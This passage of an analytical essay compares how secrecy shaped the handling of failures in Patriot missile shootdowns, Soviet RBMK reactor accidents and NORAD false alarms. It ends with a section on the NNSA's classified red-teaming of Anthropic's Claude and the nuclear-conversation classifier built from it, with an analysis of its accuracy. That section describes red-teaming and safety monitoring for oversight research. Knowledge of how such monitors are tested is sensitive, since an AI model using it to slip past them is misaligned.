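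Before firing, the crew sent the Tornado an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. The crew's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the pilot and navigator did not know their aircraft was not responding. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

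The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

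The inquiry listed eight contributing factors, five of them about Patriot and its crew. US Central Command published its finding on the same day. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder in the British aircraft and said that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Someone who read only the American finding would have looked for faults in aircraft transponders, whereas the British inquiry also identified problems with the classification rules, the training and the missing communications.

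### The F/A-18 shootdown

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, which operators called "ghost tracks". A second radar's report of the same track would therefore not have been an independent check, because interference between the radars could have caused both reports.

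*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of the firing. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

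On 2 April the tactical director at battalion headquarters saw the false track and, to prepare for a possible engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley believes that the missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the nearby F/A-18. The precaution that commanders had adopted after the first shootdown thus contributed to the second, because it meant that an order to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

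Hawley's account differs from the official summary, in which a command center ordered the launch of two missiles, according to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database. The summary came out after more than 20 months and did not explain why operators were fooled. The two accounts imply different remedies, since better identification training would not stop a launcher from firing when someone changes its status. Hawley wrote from inside the Army, 14 years after the event. His account deserves weight on how the system worked, but he could not know for certain what the tactical director intended.

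### Why crews trusted the system

In August 2003 the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee to the secretary of defense, began a wider review, which identified three shortfalls (Defense Science Board 2005). First, the Mode 4 identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot and other air-defense systems did not reliably share their radar pictures, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks much better than the Iraq war.

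Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the board gave as 4,000 to one. If the system had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew trained to believe every report would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any automated alarm for a rare event, including one in a hospital or a bank.

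Hawley's explanation starts with Patriot's success in 1991, which left the Army with too much faith in the system's automatic mode. That mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed for the start of a nuclear war, when almost anything on its radar at the edge of space would be a target. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Early studies had shown that its automatic logic was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the Gulf War because Scuds moved too fast for people to manage each step.

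Supervising an automated system is also harder than its designers tend to assume. Operators watch for long periods while nothing happens, lose their feel for normal operation, and then have to understand an unusual situation immediately. An Army general described this to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Meanwhile, the Army had shortened training and relied on less experienced crews. According to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

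Warnings preceded the shootdowns. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war and similar incidents in later operational tests. *Machine Failing* cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found that testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper for the air-defense community that drew on existing automation research and urged caution, but he says it had no effect. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the head of the Army's inquiry, and one of the investigators told him it had "predicted everything that happened".

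Readers know of that praise only from Hawley, and he concedes that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing. Still, secrecy can explain at most part of the failure, because people who had all the access they needed did not act. The research on automation was available, the paper's author worked for the Army, and the near misses had happened to the Army's own crews.

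Hawley accepts automation because a crew could not handle a mass missile attack by hand. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that approval, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more came after the change.

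By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. During tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred when events departed from the script.

### What stayed classified

The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Its public summary, which the board posted online in March 2005 according to SpaceNews, has only a few pages of findings. It states that Mode 4 performed very poorly but gives no failure rate or cause. Its list of briefings includes one by the National Security Agency on Mode 4 security. This suggests that part of the explanation concerned encryption, which there are strong reasons to keep secret. The British summary likewise calls the missile criteria too broad without giving the speeds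 and angles, which an enemy could have used to disguise a missile as an aircraft.

People could still apply lessons from the sanitized versions without knowing the secret details. The British did, although the system that fired belonged to another country. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF after takeoff. The ministry reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, later used the Tornado case to teach that automatic systems work within the limits people give them.

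Designers of other automated systems could also learn not to treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy, and not to let a change of status trigger an action by itself. The second lesson became clear only with accounts such as Hawley's. Someone building another radar network would have needed more detail, especially the exact conditions that produced the false tracks. The public accounts describe the effect but omit the distances, frequencies or settings needed to reproduce it. For the Dhahran failure, by contrast, GAO published the register size and the error at each running time.

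Public records can also introduce errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* lists the F/A-18 shootdown as a failure of an AI system deployed by the US Navy, although the Army operated the battery and the label "AI" is doubtful.

### Whether deaths or an ally forced disclosure

Under a standing practice, Britain's Ministry of Defence prepares a nontechnical summary for Parliament after a full inquiry into a serious military aircraft accident (Ministry of Defence, *Military aircraft accident summary*). The junior defense minister Ivor Caplin placed the Tornado summary in the House of Commons Library on 14 May 2004 (Caplin 2004). The loss of the aircraft triggered this practice, so the ministry did not have to decide separately whether to inform the public.

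British investigators also had access that no journalist could get. They read witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army's parallel inquiry, and they called its cooperation excellent. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, however, said the British investigation took 12 months partly because of difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. Notifying the families took another two months.

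Central Command released its Tornado finding on the day Britain published, about 14 months after the shootdown. The F/A-18 finding, which involved no ally, took at least six months longer, although the shootdowns were only ten days apart. This suggests that the British timetable sped up the American release, but two cases are too few to prove it. The F/A-18 inquiry may have been harder, and the Defense Science Board was still hearing an "additional assessment" of it in March 2004. In February 2004, the Texas television investigation *Blue On Blue* described both shootdowns as "cloaked in the secrecy" of an Army investigation (Riggs, 2004).

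The 28 deaths at Dhahran created pressure to explain what had happened, but the Army's first statement left out the simplest remedy. The details came out because a news agency could use the Freedom of Information Act and a member of Congress could send auditors. The F/A-18 pilot's death led to an official summary that omitted the main cause. Deaths made complete silence difficult, but how much useful detail emerged depended on who had the power to demand it.

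The public record contains much less about the failures that killed nobody. In a third incident in 2003, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it, and no one was hurt. The Defense Science Board's summary describes this incident in one sentence. Hawley's reference to the near misses of 1991 is just as short and includes no dates, units or causes.

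## Nuclear precedents: a hidden reactor accident and leaked missile-warning false alarms

The Patriot failures killed people, which forced some disclosure. Two Cold War nuclear programs had failures that outsiders might never have noticed. In the Soviet Union, the ministry that ran the Leningrad nuclear power plant largely withheld the causes of a 1975 accident there, and a reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. In the United States, warning computers falsely indicated Soviet missile attacks once in November 1979 and twice in June 1980. Newspapers reported the false alarms within days, and Congress investigated.

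### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The Leningrad plant had the first RBMK-1000, a reactor that uses graphite to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction and water flowing through pressure tubes to carry off the heat. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program under an uninformative name. The later plants at Kursk and Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident mostly from memoirs, because the investigators' conclusions remain unpublished.

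On the night of 30 November 1975, the reactor was running at half power so that operators could take one of its two turbines out for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, which was still running at full load, and the safety systems shut the reactor down. A reactor that has just stopped builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and can make a restart almost impossible for a day or two. The deputy shift chief ordered an immediate restart. To overcome the xenon, the operators broke the plant's rules by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction.

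Only the region of the core around fuel channel 13-33 came back to power. The operators raised the power too quickly, so the fuel there overheated and the channel burst. The senior reactor engineer, Mikhail Karrask, then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The plant later removed nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that radio and television told people in the region to stay indoors, but an engineer on the shift, Abakumov, wrote that nobody warned them.

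Abakumov blamed Karrask, who had also adjusted the detectors of a protective system so that he could raise the power. Karrask maintained that the shift had prevented a disaster and deserved awards instead of the reprimands it got. Both men had reputations at stake, but they had worked under the same pressure. Managers put the output plan first, and shifts at Leningrad often broke the rules to meet it.

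The RBMK design made such shortcuts dangerous. Its cooling water absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. When the water boils away, the graphite still slows neutrons, so the reaction can speed up and the added heat makes more steam. Engineers measure such changes in units of beta, the small share of neutrons that fission releases with a delay. An increase of more than one beta makes power rise too fast for control rods to follow. The designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add two beta at first and then shut the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 instead gave an increase of five beta, enough for the reactor to run away.

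### Who learned the causes

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building investigated the accident at its own plant. The Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same kind of reactor, but its representatives could not join the investigation or read the files, according to an account that Yusov and colleagues cite. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share it with Ministry of Power employees. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel.

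Experts inside the ministry investigated further, and in May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's physics, called for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. A ministry commission recommended urgent work to test whether the existing system was adequate. A Soviet commission that reviewed the records in 1991 found that nobody had carried out these recommendations. Its report is an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote the main text for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy.

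After Leningrad, the designers added control rods and local automatic controls. They also set a minimum of 15 for the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the control-rod capacity remaining in the core as an equivalent number of rods. Chernobyl's newer units received the extra equipment, and its operators received the rule but no account of the accident that had prompted it.

Other secret channels worked quickly. The KGB's *On the Emergency at Chernobyl NPP* (1982) went to KGB offices in Moscow and Kiev one day after an emergency involving failed fuel at Chernobyl's Unit 1. But the KGB did not design reactors, and the advisory group found that the accidents of 1975 and 1982 led to "very limited design modifications" at most.

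### The control-rod finding of 1983

Engineers measured a second fault in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor exploded 28 months later.

Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the operator withdrew the absorber, but it was shorter than the core, so 1.25 meters of water remained beneath it when the rod was fully withdrawn. When the rod came down, the graphite first pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

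The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Calculations made after the Chernobyl accident, which the IAEA annex reports, gave these effects for an emergency shutdown:

| Operating reactivity margin | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than one beta in the first six seconds |
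| 7 rods | Increase in reactivity during the first eight seconds |

The Kurchatov Institute wrote on 23 December 1983 that the emergency system could add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". The engineers who supervised the startups proposed a new rod design and a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. In February 1984 the chief design organization told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to set that limit at 150 rods, but it never did. Many engineers apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

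The limit would have given little protection anyway, because according to the Soviet commission it would still have allowed a margin of three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. Redesigning the rods would have removed the fault.

### What the operators at Chernobyl knew

On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell unexpectedly and xenon built up. To keep the reactor running, the staff withdrew most of the control rods, much as the Leningrad shift had done. At the end of the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

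The operators knew the 15-rod rule, and they had already broken it for more than six hours on the morning and early afternoon of 25 April. But they thought it was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. They also could not easily check the margin, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

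The advisory group also found that staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Borets had known that something had gone wrong there, so the accident was not a complete secret at Chernobyl, but its explanation was.

Operators will break a limit more readily if they think it exists for convenience than if they know that crossing it can disable the emergency system. The Soviet commission thought that the Chernobyl staff might have acted differently if they had understood the danger. That is plausible, but no one can test it, and these operators broke other rules that night.

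### From the first explanation to INSAG-7

In August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA in Vienna that an improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the accident. They did not mention the rod fault, although the designers had known of it for more than two years. The advisory group found the explanation plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. Nuclear Engineering International later noted that spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry also emphasized human error, which helped them assure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

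Foreign analysts then tried to reproduce the accident from the data released in Vienna. Some could not match the timing of the power surge, so they proposed that the descending rods had added to the reaction. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. Skeel later found the missing step in the Patriot clock error in much the same way.

In 1992 the advisory group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the Soviet system for regulating it. It withdrew several accusations against the operators, including INSAG-1's false claim that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. The group said that the fall in coolant flow had probably started the surge and that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor", but admitted that nobody knew for certain. It still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged",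 above all their decision to change the test on the spot.

Dyatlov (1995) objected in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* that the group had also kept mistaken claims about the cooling water. Anatoly Dyatlov had supervised the test as deputy chief engineer and gone to prison for it, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design. The Soviet commission worked for the nuclear regulator, which had its own reason to stress the designers' faults, although the commission also called the regulator lax.

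### Whether secrecy caused the repetition

Yusov and colleagues call the ministry's secrecy an indirect factor in the Chernobyl accident, and suggest that an open investigation of the Leningrad accident might have prevented Chernobyl. Secrecy explains well why the Ministry of Power's staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad. It is a much less convincing explanation for why operators might not have known about the effect of the control rods, because the chief design organization wrote to all the plants about it and engineers had measured it in Unit 4 itself. If the operators on shift never heard of it, the information was not passed on even though everyone involved was allowed to have it.

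The people responsible for the design could learn about its faults without a leak, from the warnings of 1976, a 1980 study by the design institute showing that a low margin made the reactor less stable, and the measurements of 1983. One proposal to offset the rod effect dates from February 1977, which suggests that they predicted the effect years before anyone measured it. They may still not have realized that these faults could destroy a reactor, because Soviet computers were poor and three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident.

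Cost also mattered. The designers accepted the dangerous response to steam because the same design let each load of fuel last longer, which made electricity cheaper. They also designed the emergency system to avoid abrupt shutdowns that would disturb the power grid. Adding absorbers to make the reactor safer required more highly enriched fuel. But cost alone can't account for the delay, because some corrections were simple. The authorities could have reset the rods' upper stops in 1984 to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core. They announced that change less than six weeks after the explosion, along with plans to add absorbers and double the minimum margin to 30 rods.

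Openness might not have been enough either. The lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania were public, but the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

Secrecy probably did the most harm by leaving the decision to act to people who had reasons to wait. No one outside the responsible organizations had both the evidence and the authority to make them act. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. The Ministry of Power could not read the Leningrad files, foreign specialists had incomplete data on the design, and the public knew almost nothing.

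### The false alarm of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, watches for missile attacks. On the morning of 9 November 1979, its computers showed a large Soviet attack on displays at NORAD, the Pentagon, the alternate command center and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

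Officers contacted the radar sites and checked the satellites that detect launches, found no sign of a missile, and judged the warning false within about six minutes. The data looked like a real attack because a test scenario written to simulate one had entered the live warning system from a computer that technicians were using to test software.

The New York Times reported the alarm on 11 November. Three days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to express his concern. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, told colleagues in a now-declassified memo that such alerts were not rare. "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me," he wrote. Shulman had a clearance and had evidently heard of earlier alarms, but he was not in charge of NORAD.

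The Air Force responded by building a separate facility where technicians could test software without touching the live system. This closed the route by which the test data had entered, but it did not change the lines that carried NORAD's messages to other commands.

### The failed chip of June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. Officers telephoned NORAD, where the displays showed no attack. Bomber crews started their engines while commanders conferred, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The officers concluded that the warning was false because the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on the screens changed without any sensible pattern and differed between command centers.

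NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration to see if the fault would return, and it did on 6 June. Crews started their engines again before officers dismissed the second warning. Engineers traced the fault to a chip in a communications device.

NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip occasionally changed a zero to a two, so a routine test message became a report of two, 20 or 200 missiles. The system did not compare the outgoing message with the sensor data or check it properly for transmission errors, and replacing the chip alone would not have fixed that.

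The press reported the first June alarm within three days, and later that month the Pentagon publicly identified the chip. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents. The price made the story memorable but drew attention away from the message design, the fault that other engineers could most usefully look for in their own systems.

### What the inquiries changed

In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the people in the warning system had correctly judged the false data and prevented an irrevocable response. They also published figures on how often officers had to make such judgments. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about missile sightings and 147 more serious ones to decide whether an event was a possible threat. Most followed real events, such as Soviet test launches, so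 these are not counts of computer failures. But the figures let outsiders who had heard about only a few alarms see how many ordinary warnings there had been, which is rare for a secret program.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO examined why the computers were unreliable. The report came out on 20 May, during two days of hearings recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Aerospace Defense Command's (NORAD) attack warning system* (1981). A program to upgrade the computers had begun in 1968 and was still incomplete. GAO blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt computers that did not suit the mission.

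NORAD had known much of this for years. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), officials realized soon after the original computers entered service in 1966 that they would not meet growing needs for long. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then included NORAD in a program to standardize military computers, although NORAD had concluded that the chosen machines were inadequate. The wider command network had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade, according to an official document cited in a June 1981 newspaper report, *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*. The Americans, like the Soviet designers, left a known weakness in service, but American auditors could read the records and question officials about them in public.

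The Air Force promptly addressed the specific faults by replacing the chip, ending test messages that resembled attack warnings and adding checks on outgoing data. GAO testified that by 1985 the Air Force had spent over $16 million on the chip problem, test procedures and the test facility, and had changed how it managed the system. The department had also added backup systems (GAO, 1985).

Publicity and audits could get a circuit fixed, but the larger problems, including procurement delays, lasted much longer. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, notes that false events were continuing and that the system still used incompatible computers. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of development, none of five modernization programs had put even its first phase into operation. In 1991 GAO reported that the work would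 cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress.

The effect of the inquiries is also hard to separate from what the Air Force would have done anyway. It began work on the test facility before the senators reported, and its engineers found the chip without help from Congress. The inquiries clearly added a public record and repeated checks on progress. They probably added money and urgency too, but there is no comparable NORAD failure from the same years that stayed secret to compare with.

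### Sagan and the high-reliability researchers

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the NORAD alarms as evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. Sagan added a political argument about why organizations fail to learn from their accidents.

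Learning by trial and error requires people to find out that an error happened and agree on its cause. Sagan gave several reasons why this can fail. Causes are often ambiguous, so people can choose the explanation that protects their careers or their organization's budget. Operators who expect punishment report fewer mistakes. Secrecy keeps the remaining reports from other organizations, and often from other parts of the same one, so fewer people can challenge a convenient explanation.

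One of his cases shows how a near miss kept secret can be followed by a similar one. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida, due to hit before anyone could respond. No explosion followed, and the operators discovered that a test tape simulating an attack had been running as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, test data again entered live warning channels. The equipment was different and 17 years had passed, so one cannot say that the first event caused the second. But both came from mixing simulated attacks with real warnings, and the public learned of the first only decades later.

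Leningrad fits Sagan's argument even better. The ministry blamed a defective tube for that accident, the Soviet delegation to Vienna blamed operators for Chernobyl, and both explanations protected the reactor's designers. Sagan's theory attributes both the secrecy and the designers' delay to what organizations want to protect.

He had argued against the work of Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley, who studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organizations put safety ahead of short-term output, kept backups for people as well as machines, let junior staff stop an operation and trained constantly. In an often-repeated example from the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted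 aircraft while the crew searched for it, and the sailor received a commendation. The Leningrad shift, by contrast, had reason to hide a mistake that would reduce output.

La Porte replied to Sagan in a 1994 article called *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that Sagan had turned descriptions of unusual organizations into a theory that good management can prevent accidents. La Porte wrote that the Berkeley group had never claimed to know which conditions were sufficient to prevent accidents, and had asked only how some organizations had so few failures. He saw the group's work as complementary to Perrow's.

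This objection is fair, and it narrows the disagreement. The NORAD alarms support part of each view. Officers had independent sensors and used them well under pressure, as the Berkeley researchers would expect. Yet the new test facility did not prevent the next alarm, which came through a different component, as Perrow and Sagan would expect. That nobody launched a weapon is good evidence that the checks worked on those days, but it is weak evidence of how many more false alarms the system could survive.

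The two sides disagree even less about secrecy. La Porte's later work lists scrutiny by informed outsiders among the conditions that help organizations stay reliable. An aircraft carrier keeps secrets from the public, but its crew can watch the whole flight deck, and other parts of the Navy inspect it. The military can therefore learn from failures it keeps secret when enough people inside can see them and are free to report them. The Leningrad inquiry, by contrast, excluded even the ministry that was about to run reactors of the same type.

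### Who could order a correction, and when they knew

Both governments had people who knew about the failures almost immediately. The cases differ in who else found out:

| Failure | Who with power over the system learned of it | Corrections that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, November 1975 | The weapons ministry and the reactor's designers, within months | More rods, local controls and a minimum margin, but no faster shutdown system before 1986 |
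| Control rods, late 1983 | The designers and scientific supervisors, within weeks | None before the Chernobyl accident |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | NORAD within minutes, Congress within days | A separate test facility |
| NORAD chip, June 1980 | NORAD within minutes, Congress within days | A new chip, different test messages and error checks |

Congress controlled the budget, could send auditors and could require generals to explain themselves in public, although it could not redesign a warning system itself. No comparable body oversaw the Soviet designers. For most of the period, the regulator depended on the ministry it supervised. The operators who bore the risk could not order new rods, but they could have kept more rods in the core if someone had told them why it mattered.

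The two cases differed in more than secrecy. Modifying a fleet of power reactors was a larger job than changing the format of a test message, and the Soviet Union differed from the United States in many other ways. NORAD's failures were also easy to recognize because the predicted missiles never arrived. At Leningrad, the evidence was a burst tube, which a manufacturing defect could also explain. Investigators needed the operating data to determine whether a defect was the cause, and the ministry controlled access to that data.

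## Secret testing and red-teaming of AI models

When a government agency secretly tests a commercial AI model, the agency controls the questions and the company controls the model, whereas the ministry at Leningrad controlled everything. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude this way in 2024. Some of what its testers learned reached Anthropic, and a little reached the public.

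### The nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude would help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Testers grading its answers have to know which technical details are correct and which matter, and much of that knowledge is classified. A tester without a clearance could see that Claude had answered a worrying question but might not be able to tell whether the answer revealed a real secret or was wrong. Anthropic said in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that the sensitivity of nuclear information made such risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

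National Nuclear Security Administration staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment. In that environment, testers could use classified knowledge to write questions and grade the answers.

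Neither organization has published the findings. Outsiders do not know how many questions the testers asked, how often Claude gave dangerous help, or whether the newer model was riskier than the older one.

### From secret findings to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying nuclear conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter flags emails.

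The NNSA could not share its classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated these prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples the NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The NNSA checked how the classifier labeled them, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

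Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind were in the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% of the harmful share, h:

- 0.052 × h = 0.038
- h ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The absence of false alarms on the 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still produce that result about one time in 20.

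Harmful conversations are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so the calculation for Patriot's false alarms applies here too. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, provided enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, although the prompts were deliberately worrying. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic.

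The test figures may also be too favorable. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic did not say whether it had held some prompts back from development for the final test. If it had not, the classifier would probably do worse on new prompts.

### What the public and other developers received

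Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The offer was voluntary, and Anthropic named no company that had accepted it. It also didn't make clear whether other developers would get the indicators from Anthropic or have to arrange access with the NNSA.

| Material | Who is known to have it |
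|---|---|
| Findings of the red-teaming | The NNSA; it is not public how much Anthropic learned |
| Risk indicators | The NNSA and Anthropic |
| Synthetic test prompts | The NNSA and Anthropic |
| The classifier | Anthropic, which offered its approach to other developers |
| Accuracy figures | Everyone |

This is one of the better outcomes of a secret test, because a developer could protect its users without learning which questions had produced dangerous answers. But the published figures describe the classifier, not how dangerous Claude would be without it. A rival would want to know that before deciding whether its own model needed a similar safeguard.

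### What replication would require

The classifier test would be the easier part to repeat. An independent team would need the classifier, the prompts and the agreed labels, and ideally it would write new prompts. It would also need its own nuclear experts, because the NNSA both supplied the indicators and checked the labels. A high score therefore shows that the classifier agrees with the NNSA. If the indicators left out a kind of dangerous conversation, the test could miss it too.

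To repeat the red-teaming, the team would need the same versions of Claude with the same settings, a secure system approved for the work, and a record of the original questions, answers and grading rules. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team would have to ask each question repeatedly. Team members would also have to hold clearances and have a need-to-know.

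Evaluators with security clearances could discover that the first team had graded too generously or overlooked a whole line of questioning. Finding cleared evaluators who are also independent would be harder. The Energy Department's national laboratories have the expertise, but they helped develop the classifier.

Even a fully independent cleared team could not replace public checking. If it concluded that the 94.8% figure was wrong, it would need permission to publish its reasons. Readers who had relied on the word of Anthropic and the NNSA would then have to rely on the team's word too. No government office would have known to invite Skeel, who could correct the account of Dhahran because GAO's figures were public. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026 could also publish their own account.

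The same problem arises with the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that federally funded research and development centers assess models as a third party. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

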